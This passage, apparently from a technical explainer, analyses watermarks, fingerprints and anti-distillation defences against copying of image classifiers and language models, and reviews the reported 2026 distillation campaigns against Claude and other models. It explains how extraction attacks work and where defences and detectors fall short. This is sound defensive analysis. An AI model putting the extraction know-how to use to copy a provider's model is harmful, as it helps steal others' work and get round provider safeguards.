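Label-only copies inherited less of the first three marks, as expected, since their training data contains less of the source model's output. But the marks didn't disappear completely, and DeepTracer stayed far above its 20% threshold.

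Whether the abstract-art triggers pass into the copy seems to depend on the attacker's queries. The triggers have nothing to do with the classes in CIFAR-10, yet nearly half of them worked in the copy trained on probabilities for varied public photographs. When the attacker queried with altered versions of original training images, only 10% worked, about the same as in an unmarked model. The public photographs seem to reveal parts of the source model's behaviour that images of its own classes don't. The copy trained on them was also more accurate, at 80% compared with 63%, which may account for some of the difference.

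### What the label term does to a mark in the outputs

The labels in a distillation loss can be true labels, which contain no information about a watermark, or the source model's top choices, which contain some only where the watermark changes them. Giving the label term more weight should therefore weaken a watermark in the source model's probabilities.

Take two classes and a temperature of 4. The source model's top class leads by 3 in logits, and the mark raises this lead to 3.2. The label is the top class. If the copy is flexible enough to fit this input on its own, training stops when the two terms balance:

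α · T · (q_T − p_T) = (1 − α) · (1 − q)

Here p_T, q_T and q are the probabilities of the top class. Solving this with and without the mark gives:

| Mixing weight | Copy's lead, unmarked source model | Copy's lead, marked source model | Share of the mark that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 3.02 | 3.22 | 98% |
| α = 0.5 | 3.18 | 3.36 | 87% |
| α = 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.99 | 59% |

The label term mainly increases both leads. It removes little of the difference between them because its push on a confident copy is small and changes slowly as the lead grows. By this reasoning, an attacker has to put most of the weight on the labels before much of the mark disappears, and by then the copy is learning mostly from them. But a real copy can't fit each input separately, and a faint pattern may be one of the first things it fails to learn.

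The published results say less about this than they seem to at first. Karim and colleagues used a different label weight on each of three image datasets:

| Dataset | Weight on the label term | Message length | Errors in the logit mark | Copies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet | 0.19 | 128 bits | 0% | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.41 | 64 bits | 11.1% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 32 bits | 31.3% | 0 of 5 |

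The errors rise with the weight on the labels, as expected from the argument. But the owner also wrote each bit about six times as strongly on MiniImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes in which to repeat the message. The CIFAR-10 source models had 14% errors before anyone copied them. It is unclear how much of the difference, if any, comes from the label term.

The main CIFAR-100 result shows that a logit mark can survive a label weight of 0.41. For trigger marks such as DeepTracer, 99% of triggers worked in the copy trained on probabilities and 75% in the copy trained only on labels. Both kinds of training data pass the mark on, so a mixture probably would too.

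An owner can find out whether a watermark passes into copies of a particular model by training copies across the grid of temperatures and mixing weights from the earlier test, then scoring each copy for both the watermark and accuracy. If the attacker could have both true labels and the model's top choices, the grid should include copies trained with each. The accurate copies' watermark scores matter most, since an attacker has little reason to keep the other copies.

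## Fingerprints: recognising a copy by behaviour it was not given on purpose

Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint relies on quirks that the source model picked up in ordinary training. Fingerprinting usually doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and an owner can fingerprint a model that is already in use.

The owner looks for inputs on which the source model answers differently from other good models. One might be a picture of a cat, slightly altered so that the source model answers "frog" while models from other developers still answer "cat". The owner collects perhaps 100 such inputs, sends them to a suspect model and measures how often its answers match the source model's. If the match rate reaches a threshold, the owner treats the suspect as a copy.

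Researchers usually score a fingerprint by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a higher match rate than a randomly chosen independent model. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so an owner can't use it to work out how many accusations would be wrong.

### Why distilled copies are hard to recognise

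Someone who steals the model file can disguise it by fine-tuning it (training it further) or pruning it (removing some of its weights). The disguised model keeps most of the original weights, so its decision boundaries, where the answer changes from one class to another, move only a little. A distilled copy starts from new weights, and training fits its boundaries to the original's only around the attacker's queries, which may be far from the owner's secret inputs.

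Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, tested a method called AnaFP against both kinds of theft. These are its AUCs:

| What the thief did | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned the model | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| Fine-tuned it | 0.979 | 0.954 |
| Trained it to resist adversarial examples | 0.983 | 0.930 |
| Distilled it | 0.756 | 0.596 |
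| Pruned it, then distilled it | 0.689 | 0.574 |

The overall AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.893, but the result for distillation was only slightly better than chance. The overall figure is higher because it covers six kinds of theft, and in the other five the thief keeps the original weights. Only the distillation result is relevant to an owner whose model is available only through queries.

### How far past the boundary to go

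AnaFP starts from a training image that the source model classifies very confidently, since independent models will probably classify it correctly too. It finds the smallest change δ that alters the source model's answer, then multiplies δ by a factor s greater than 1. If s is barely above 1, a small shift in the decision boundary undoes the fingerprint, but if s is large, independent models may change their answers too.

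Suppose that the new class gains on the old one at a rate c as the image crosses the boundary. In the source model, the new class then leads by about (s − 1) · c · |δ|. If no logit of the copy differs from the source model's by more than ε, the copy's lead is smaller by at most 2ε. The copy therefore gives the same answer if:

s > 1 + 2ε / (c · |δ|)

An independent model starts with a lead of at least m for the original class. If its logits change by at most L per unit of distance, that lead shrinks by at most 2L · s · |δ|. The independent model therefore keeps its original answer if:

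s < m / (2L · |δ|)

With |δ| = 0.5, c = 10, m = 8 and L = 2, the upper limit is 4. For a fine-tuned model with ε = 2, the lower limit is 1.8, so any value between 1.8 and 4 works. For a distilled copy with ε = 8, the lower limit is 4.2, which exceeds the upper limit, so no value works.

Nobody can measure ε, m and L for every possible model, so Yang and colleagues estimated them from six altered or distilled versions of the source model and six independent models. On CIFAR-10, no image met both conditions, even when they ignored the most extreme fifth of the estimates for m and L. They used the medians instead, which left 56 fingerprints, but with medians the two conditions no longer guarantee how any particular suspect model will classify a fingerprint.

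### Choosing inputs that carry over to copies

An owner can also make trial copies and use them to search for inputs that identify copies. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum did this in 2021 with conferrable examples, which are adversarial examples that transfer to copies of the source model but not to independent models. To find them, the owner has to train many models of both kinds.

*Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) compared conferrable examples with IPGuard, an earlier fingerprint that uses inputs near the source model's decision boundaries. Against CIFAR-10 copies trained on probabilities, conferrable examples had an AUC of 0.90 and IPGuard 0.81. Conferrable examples took seven hours to prepare, and IPGuard took eight minutes. Against copies also trained to resist adversarial examples, the AUCs fell to 0.52 and 0.54 respectively. Both fingerprints consist of adversarial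 examples, so a copy that resists such examples does not match the fingerprint.

*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses inputs near the point where the boundaries of all classes meet. On CIFAR-100, the owner alters an image until the source model gives one class a probability of about 11% and each of the other 99 about 0.9%. The leading class's logit is then 2.5 higher than any other, which leaves some room for a copy's boundaries to differ from the source's. Each fingerprint is a group of five such images. The owner keeps the 40 groups that best separate nine stolen versions of the source model, three of them distilled, from nine independent models.

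Each group has its own threshold, which is an average of the mean match rates for stolen and independent models, weighted by the inverse of their standard deviations. If stolen models match 80% of a group's images on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent models match 30%, with a standard deviation of 20, the threshold is 63%, which is 1.67 standard deviations from each mean. On CIFAR-10, using separate thresholds instead of a common one raised the overall AUC from 0.812 to 0.893. Against distilled copies, IrisFP reached an AUC of 0.927 on CIFAR-100 and 0.853 on Fashion-MNIST.

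*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains each fingerprint input together with a small linear classifier that uses the suspect model's output to estimate whether it is stolen, rather than comparing its answers directly with the source model's. The final score is the average of 100 such estimates. In the main tests, the fingerprints were trained using only the source model, one independent model, and snapshots saved during the training of each. On CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.996 for fine-tuned models and 0.786 for distilled copies. For a model that predicts a property of proteins, the figures were 1.000 and 0.534. No distilled copies were used to train the fingerprints, which may explain part of the gap.

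The higher score for IrisFP doesn't establish that it is the better method, because details of the test can apparently matter as much as the choice of method. The same four researchers wrote the AnaFP, IrisFP and LiteGuard papers, and they tested an older fingerprint called ADV-TRA for comparison. Against distilled copies of a CIFAR-100 model with the same design, ADV-TRA had an AUC of 0.561 in the AnaFP paper and 0.816 in the LiteGuard paper, where it beat LiteGuard.

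### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Guan and colleagues proposed a fingerprint called SAC (sample correlation), which checks whether the suspect model produces similar outputs for the same pairs of inputs as the source model. The owner runs both models on the same set of inputs and, for each model, computes the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, which is 1 when the two outputs have the same proportions. A small average difference between the two models' similarities suggests copying.

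Here is how three models might respond to two ambiguous images:

| Model | Output for image A | Output for image B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | (0.48, 0.46, 0.06) | 0.999 |
| Copy | (0.44, 0.51, 0.05) | (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 1.000 |
| Independent model | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | 0.300 |

The copy's top choice differs from the source model's for both images, while the independent model's matches once, so counting matches would wrongly point to the independent model. SAC points to the copy because the copy, like the source, treats the two images as alike, and the independent model doesn't.

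Ordinary images are less useful for this test because most good models give them similar outputs. Guan and colleagues therefore tried harder images, using either images that both the source model and the owner's distilled copies misclassify or photographs with patches of other photographs pasted in. The patched photographs took less than five seconds to prepare. Both kinds identified distilled CIFAR-10 copies with an AUC of 1.00. For copies that the attacker had trained to resist adversarial examples, the AUC was 1.00 with misclassified images and 0.92 with patched ones.

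Guan and colleagues trained 20 independent models, five in each of four designs. With no false alarms among 20 such models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%.

### Testing for knowledge of the training data

Dataset inference looks for signs that a suspect model has learned from the owner's private training data. As *Holmes* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the owner first finds, for each image, the smallest change that would move the model's answer to each class. The owner then trains a classifier to distinguish private training images from public ones by the sizes of these changes. If the classifier scores the suspect significantly higher on private images than on public ones, the owner concludes that the suspect is stolen.

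This test can also wrongly flag innocent developers' models. Zhu and colleagues report that it is prone to error when the suspect's training data resemble the owner's, because both models learn many of the same features. For example, if two hospitals train classifiers on similar scans, each could appear to have learned from the other's data. Statistical significance does not prevent this error, because it rules out chance but not similar datasets as the explanation.

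Holmes tries to remove what the models have in common. It is for classifiers that an owner has fine-tuned from a large pretrained vision model. The owner makes two further models:

- For the first, the owner corrupts the training images that the source model learned best, adding a trigger and a wrong label. This model keeps its general skill but loses much of what was specific to those images.
- For the second, the owner fine-tunes the same pretrained model without those images. It stands in for an innocent model with related training data.

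The owner then measures how the outputs of the source model and the second model each differ from the first model's. The owner trains a classifier to tell these two sets of differences apart and applies it to the suspect. The classifier can therefore detect what is specific to the source model's data, rather than what any model trained on similar images would learn.

### A threshold with a proof

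*CREDIT* measures the mutual information between two models, which is how much knowing one model's numbers reduces the uncertainty about the other's. It uses the models' embeddings, or internal features. The owner adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the source model's embeddings, which limits how much information any other model can share with them. For n test images, the limit is:

β = n · Δ² / (2σ²)

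Here Δ is the largest distance between the embeddings of neighbouring inputs. The threshold for an accusation is:

τ = β · (1 − ρ · exp(−Q · β / (η · d · n)))

Q is the attacker's query budget, d is the length of an embedding, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. The threshold rises with Q because a copy trained on more answers should share more information with the source model. Because CREDIT adds noise, it isn't purely a fingerprint. The noise lowered a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 94.7%.

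Against distilled CIFAR-10 copies, CREDIT had an AUC of 1.00 for all four network designs tested, while IPGuard's ranged from 0.41 to 0.68. The competing methods' scores are consistent with a comparison of nine copies and nine independent models. With so few independent models, CREDIT's false-positive rate could still be as high as 28%.

The word "certified" refers to a proof that limits both kinds of error. The chance of accusing an independent model is at most:

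exp(−2n · g² / C²)

Here g is the gap between the threshold and the model's expected score, and C grows with the logarithm of n. A similar formula limits the chance of missing a copy. The proof assumes that the expected score is below the threshold for independent models and above it for copies. It therefore covers errors caused by an unlucky choice of test images, but not errors caused by an independent model that really does resemble the source model.

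The limits are also loose for the paper's 1,000-image test. An independent model scored about 0.05 and a copy about 2.29. With a threshold of 1.2, roughly halfway between them, the formula gives upper limits of 75% for false accusations and 78% for missed copies, even with the most favourable estimator setting the researchers tried. Lowering the limit on false accusations to 1% would take about 38,000 images. The true error rates could be far lower than these limits.

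The independent model's score is so low that it also raises doubt about the accuracy of the estimate. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 90% of inputs. By Fano's inequality, their answers then share at least 1.76 nats of information on a test set with equal numbers of each class. Their embeddings share at least as much, since each model computes its answers from its embeddings. An accurate estimate would therefore put even two independently trained classifiers above the threshold of 1.2.

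A score of 0.05 suggests that the independent model had learned a different task or that the estimate misses most of the shared information. *CREDIT* defines independent models as ones trained on unrelated datasets, so its perfect scores are weak evidence about a competitor who trained on similar data. The test also needs the suspect's embeddings, which a service doesn't reveal if it returns only probabilities or labels.

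### Where to set the threshold

Distilled copies often match only part of a fingerprint, and independent models match some of it too. Suppose an owner has 100 fingerprint inputs and tries them on ten distilled copies and ten independent models. These match counts are invented:

- Copies: 71, 66, 62, 58, 55, 51, 47, 43, 38, 31
- Independent models: 52, 45, 41, 36, 33, 29, 26, 22, 18, 14

| Matches needed for an accusation | Copies caught | Independent models accused |
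|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 40 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 60 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The copy has more matches in 88 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. With any threshold low enough to catch most of the copies, the owner would also accuse at least one innocent developer. A fine-tuned version of the source model might match 90 inputs, so an owner worried only about stolen files could set the threshold at 80 and avoid false accusations.

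The AnaFP results show the same trade-off. On CIFAR-10, AnaFP flagged 80% of distilled copies and 22% of independent models. The six older methods in the comparison all flagged fewer copies and more independent models. If an owner tested 100 suspect models, ten of them copies, AnaFP would flag eight copies and about 20 independent models, so fewer than a third of the flagged models would be copies.

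Clean models trained on similar data are the most likely to match, so the owner should include some when setting the threshold. Yang and colleagues, in the LiteGuard paper, recommend a stricter threshold to reduce false accusations, although it misses more copies. They regard a match as preliminary evidence that should lead to further tests or a formal ruling by a third party.

### What each loss term passes on

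The KL term passes on the source model's mistakes and near ties, while true labels favour the correct answers, which good models tend to share. Adding true labels may therefore make a copy look more like an independent model. Even a small label weight can correct a mistake that was close to a tie. For instance, if the source model gives the wrong class 52% and the true one 46%, a label weight of 10% is enough at T = 1.

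Many fingerprints use near ties or mistakes of this kind. But the attacker doesn't know the owner's secret inputs, so the effect on a fingerprint depends on how far these corrections spread to inputs the attacker never queried.

Guan and colleagues compared label-only copies with copies trained on both probabilities and the source model's top choices. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Fingerprint | Label-only copies | Copies trained on both |
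|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Conferrable examples | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| SAC with ordinary images | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SAC with harder images | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two of the four fingerprints worked better when the copy had learned from probabilities, which supports the idea that the KL term passes on more of the source model's behaviour. The comparison may understate the KL term's effect, because the loss in the paper has no factor of T². At T = 20, an α of 0.9 would then act like an α of about 0.02 in the full formula. The probabilities still had some influence, since copies trained on them were 0.6 to 2.9 points more accurate than copies trained only on labels.

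The researchers simulated different attackers in their distillation tests:

| Fingerprint | What the attacker had | Loss | Temperature | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Queries | KL and label terms | 20 | Source model's top choices |
| AnaFP | The model itself | KL term only | 1 | None |
| IrisFP | The model itself or an extracted copy | KL term only | 1 | None |
| LiteGuard | The model itself | KL term only | Not stated | None |
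| CREDIT | Queries | Divergence between predictions | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these papers reports a test in which the attacker mixed true labels into the loss, although the resulting copy may be the hardest to recognise. An attacker who holds the model can get exact outputs for any number of inputs, while one who can only query it may get fewer outputs or rounded ones. A copy made from these limited outputs could be less accurate and carry less of the fingerprint.

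The effect of temperature is also uncertain. A temperature above 1 could pass on more of the behaviour that a fingerprint detects, so tests at T = 1 may underestimate some fingerprints. An owner can check this by testing the fingerprint on copies from the whole grid of temperatures and mixing weights, including copies trained with true labels.

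## Language models: probabilities, text and distillation at scale

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so predicting the next token is a classification with tens of thousands of classes. The distillation loss for a response of n tokens is the average of the losses at each position:

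L = (1/n) · Σ_t [α · T² · KL(p_T ‖ q_T) + (1 − α) · (−ln q(y_t))]

Here p_T and q_T are the two models' softened probabilities for the token at position t, given the prompt and all the earlier tokens. The label y_t is the token that appears there in the training text, and q(y_t) is the copy's probability for it at a temperature of 1. Using only the label term gives ordinary training on text, which developers call supervised fine-tuning.

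The KL term needs the source model's token probabilities, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. If one model treats "unlocked" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "locked", their probabilities can't be compared token by token. For this reason, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used source models and copies from the same family in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. The label term has no such requirement, because an attacker can split any text into the copy's own tokens.

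### What sampled text reveals

An attacker who receives only text can't compute the KL term, so they can train only on the label term. But sampled text contains more information than a classifier's top choices. A language model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so less likely tokens sometimes appear.

Suppose the three classes in the worked example are tokens. The source model's probabilities are (0.946, 0.047, 0.006) and the copy's are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The gradient of the label term depends on which token the source model happened to draw:

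| Token drawn | How often | Gradient, token 1 | Gradient, token 2 | Gradient, token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 94.6% | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Token 2 | 4.7% | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 |
| Token 3 | 0.6% | 0.665 | 0.245 | −0.910 |
| *Average* | | −0.281 | 0.198 | 0.084 |

Averaged over many samples, the label term is the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities. This differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so its gradient is exactly that of the KL term at a temperature of 1. Training on enough sampled text therefore has the same objective as training on the KL term at that temperature, even though the attacker never sees the probabilities.

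The estimate is noisy, though. The source model draws token 3 about once in 157 samples, whereas a single answer from a service that returned probabilities would reveal how likely that token is. The same context also rarely occurs twice in a long response, so the copy has to learn by averaging over similar contexts.

The attacker can't soften the probabilities either, because the text doesn't contain them. If the service always picks the most likely token, the text contains only top choices, and the attacker is in the same position as a label-only attacker.

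In one experiment, Fang and colleagues measured how much training on a source model's probabilities adds to training on its text. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the source model Qwen2.5-7B wrote short explanations, and the researchers kept 15,000 with correct answers. Copies of three sizes trained on this text alone scored 59.9%, 52.6% and 45.0%. Adding an ordinary KL term raised the scores to 60.5%, 55.3% and 46.1%, gains of 0.6 to 2.7 points. Their loss has no temperature, and using one to soften the probabilities might have raised the scores further.

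### What providers return

Token probabilities were widely available from early commercial language models. Libon and colleagues report that many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, and that few deployed models still return them. They cite a 2024 attack in which Nicholas Carlini and collaborators stole part of a production language model through its public interface.

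Some providers also hold back part of the text. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and a copy trained on this reasoning trace can learn how to break a problem down. OpenAI returns summaries of these traces for its o-series models, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Summaries protect the reasoning and also reduce delays, so a provider may have more than one motive for using them.

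### The campaigns reported in 2026

Restricting probabilities doesn't stop anyone from training on text. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. They had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the company:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
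|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

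OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, as Computer Weekly reported in *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google described one campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. In April, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors of running such campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

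In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory about Chinese developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The volume of queries alone can't establish that, because it doesn't show how much worse the companies' models would have been without those queries.

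China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP.

Critics also point out that the American companies trained on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use. Training on a competitor's model outputs is also not confined to China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that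 his company xAI used output from OpenAI's models to train its own.

The published descriptions of these campaigns are about text, and none mentions matching token probabilities. Anthropic describes attackers who collected responses for direct training, generated tasks for reinforcement learning and asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. The agencies' summary lists the extraction of reasoning among the advanced tactics, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, treats such extraction as one of the most urgent problems.

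Some reported uses don't fit the distillation loss. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and those grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write answers that score well. A defence tested only against copies that imitate text could miss this use.

### Removing what the probabilities add

Fang and colleagues' defence is for services that return probabilities. It tries to remove everything that helps an attacker except the correct next token. They measure this with the conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y), where X is the text so far, Z is the source model's logits and Y is the correct next token. This is how much someone who already knows the correct token can learn about the text from the logits. If the service returned only that token, the quantity would be zero and distillation would reduce to training on text.

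The service multiplies its logits by a matrix M before computing the probabilities, so that Z′ = MZ. The paper's main theorem is:

I(X; Z′ | Y) ≤ I(X; Z | Y)

This holds because Z′ is calculated from Z alone, so it can't contain new information about the text. The theorem rules out an increase but doesn't guarantee a reduction. If M has an inverse, Z′ contains the same information as Z and the two sides are equal. The matrix in the paper is the identity matrix plus a small correction of rank 32, and matrices of this form normally have an inverse. Any protection therefore has to come from how the defender trains the matrix.

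For that training, the defender simulates an attacker with a stand-in copy. The attacker uses the combined loss with α = 0.5, correct text as the labels and no temperature. Let g be the gradient that the stand-in receives from the original logits, and g′ the gradient from the altered ones. The defender minimises:

CE(y, p′) + λ · cos(g, g′)

The first term keeps the altered probabilities p′ accurate, and the second turns the copy's gradient away from its original direction. With λ = 1, the angle between the two gradients settled at about 102 degrees in one test. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that turning the gradient reduces the mutual information.

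They tested the defence with four versions of the combined loss, including ordinary and reverse KL. The copies in the table learned to solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with the dataset's own worked solutions as labels. For each copy, the table gives the best result from the four versions:

| Copy | Text only | Probabilities added, no defence | Probabilities added, defence on | Attacker's loss in points |
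|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4% | 74.1% | 71.7% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 63.8% | 58.5% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.5% | 41.2% | 37.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.9% | 48.1% | 42.9% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% | 25.8% | 23.6% | 0.4 |

The last column assumes that the attacker ignores the probabilities whenever text alone works better. On that assumption, the defence lowers the attacker's score by between 0.4 and 4.9 points. The largest drop for any copy in the table was 12 points, for the 1.5B Qwen copy trained with one version of the loss. That copy scored 51.0%, but an attacker could have reached 58.8% by using text alone. The largest Qwen copy still scored more than three points higher with the altered probabilities than with text alone.

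The mixed loss makes this test more realistic than most tests on classifiers. However, the researchers chose the training settings that worked best without the defence and reused them with it, so the defence might be less effective against an attacker who retuned them.

The defence also reduced the source model's accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, from 53.8% to 50.4%. An attacker who could fall back on text would have lost between 2.6 and 5.0 points on the same problems. A provider could force attackers to fall back on text by withholding the probabilities, without making its own model less accurate.

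### Altering the text itself

Attackers who use only a model's text are harder to defend against. A defender can alter a classifier's probabilities without changing its top choice, but a language model's customers read the same text that the attacker trains on, so altering it to hinder the attacker also changes what customers read.

Yash Savani and collaborators proposed antidistillation sampling in 2025. The method uses a proxy model to estimate which outputs would harm a copy, as does ADS-C, which adapts it to classifiers. At each position, antidistillation sampling makes the source model more likely to pick tokens that should raise the copy's loss. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) report that their reproduction of the method sometimes generated nonsensical tokens.

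Libon and colleagues chose this method for their case study of how to describe an attacker. Under the original assumptions, the attacker sends each question once and trains on the unaltered answers. The defence then lowers the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the source model's by 20%. With a larger query budget, the copy's loss of accuracy shrank to a few percent at some settings. Attackers also did better with the original budget when they made fuller use of the answers they had.

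In the original results, the copies made at the stronger settings were less accurate than the same model before any distillation. This was a warning sign, because no attacker would keep such a copy. In the case study, the attackers' copies beat the undistilled model at every setting that left the source model with at least 70% accuracy on GSM8K.

Libon and colleagues conclude that the measured strength of a defence depends on both the defence and the assumed attacker. If a defence makes answers wrong more often, honest users will ask again, so they suggest that future tests allow the attacker at least as many queries as those users would need. Their study covers only text, so it does not show how the defence would perform if the service also returned probabilities.

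The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the suggested changes include shallower reasoning and inconsistent style. Providers could also send these users to a weaker model without telling them.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested a defence of this kind. It changes the style of the source model's reasoning, but only for users whom a separate detector has flagged as malicious. The defender collects ordinary and restyled answers to the same 200 questions, then takes the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two sets as the direction for that style. While the model writes an answer, the defence adds a vector in this direction, scaled to the size of the activations at each token.

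The defence switches at random between four styles: informal thinking aloud, irrelevant digressions, false starts that the model later corrects, and dense jargon. On GSM8K, three of the four copies lost 9% to just over 11% of their accuracy, and the strongest copy lost 6% to 7%. The effect was much weaker on multiple-choice questions.

A defender can't judge the damage to a copy from the source model's answers. When each style was used alone on GSM8K, digressions did the most harm, reducing one copy's accuracy by up to 32%, yet the source model was more accurate with digressions than with any of the other three styles.

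Ngo and Chattopadhyay state three main limits:

- The defence needs a reliable detector, which they assume and don't test. False alarms would also give honest users the altered answers.
- Altering half of the attacker's training answers did no clear harm to the copy. The damage became pronounced only when they altered at least 75%.
- A capable attacker who pays for further processing of the answers can substantially undermine the protection.

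The need for reliable detection is a serious obstacle in practice. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. If the provider flagged only half of the distillation traffic, the attacker might lose almost nothing.

### Recognising a copied language model

Text also makes copies harder to identify, because two models can express the same answer in different words. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. The owner picks an answer to which the source model assigns a low probability, then searches for text that makes the model choose that answer when the text is placed before the question. A suspect model's score is the share of these prompts on which it also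 gives the answer the owner picked.

The owner keeps a prompt only if its margin Γ in the source model is large enough. The margin is the smaller of the answer's log-odds with the added text and the negative of its log-odds without it, where the log-odds of a probability P are ln(P/(1 − P)). A margin of 3.5 means the added text raises the answer's probability from at most 3% to at least 97%.

Suppose that the log-odds for the altered prompt are at most ε_D lower in a derived model than in the source model. Suppose also that the added text raises an independent model's log-odds to at most ε_I above the source model's original level. The derived model is then more likely to give the chosen answer if:

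2Γ > ε_D + ε_I

Wu and colleagues found that values of 2.97 for ε_D and 3.98 for ε_I covered 90% of cases, which gives a margin of about 3.5. Very strong prompts also fooled more independent models, so a larger margin isn't always better. The condition resembles AnaFP's limits on how far to push an image past a decision boundary.

The average AUC across four source models was 0.986, but most of the derived models in that test were fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions that kept the original weights. In a separate distillation test, the attacker trained a Llama-2-7B model on 2,472 multiple-choice answers from Mistral-7B, using ordinary training on the chosen letters with no KL term in the loss. The copy's agreement with the source model rose from 49% to 68%, and the AUC rose from 0.31 before distillation to 0.88 after. None of three older fingerprints scored above 0.50 on the same copy.

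The increase is encouraging, but it comes from one copy. The paper lists eight independent models for Mistral, and a copy that outscored seven of them would get an AUC of 0.88. If that happened here, an owner who set the threshold low enough to catch this copy would also accuse an innocent developer.

The attacker's training questions also had the same format as the fingerprints. The test counts unclear answers as failures, so practice at answering with a single letter could have raised the score without any copying. Training the same Llama model on another model's answers to the same questions would show how much of the increase came from Mistral. An attacker who collected code or long explanations would be a harder case for the fingerprints.

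Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose PROSE in *The Shape of Ownership*. They call it a fingerprint, but it is a watermark in the sense used here because the owner adds the signal through fine-tuning. The owner trains the source model to end its answers about one subject, such as mathematics, with sentences that follow secret patterns of meaning. Each pattern fixes how the parts of a sentence relate to each other but not the words or numbers, so it can survive paraphrasing.

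To check a suspect, the owner asks 100 new questions from that subject and counts the answers that match a pattern. The threshold for an accusation is:

M · p₀ + √((M/2) · ln(1/a))

M is the number of questions, p₀ is an upper bound on how often an unmarked model matches by chance, and a is the accepted rate of false accusations. With M = 100, p₀ = 2.95% and a = 0.1%, the formula gives 21.5, which Sun and colleagues round up to 22. The guarantee applies only to suspect models whose natural match rate is below p₀, and an innocent model that favours similar sentences could exceed that rate. The main test flagged none of its unmarked models, but it included only three, so the false-positive rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

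In the distillation test, the attacker trained a copy on 1,000 responses from a marked Qwen2.5-3B model, and the researchers varied how many were answers to mathematics questions. When 50 of the responses (5%) were, the copy matched a pattern in 57 of 100 answers. At higher shares, the count levelled off at around 90. With no mathematics questions, the owner could not identify the copy. Five other methods failed at every share.

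This matches the condition for inheriting a watermark in a classifier, which is that the attacker's queries must reach the inputs the mark affects. The copy doesn't need probabilities because PROSE changes the sentences themselves, so ordinary training on the text teaches it the patterns.

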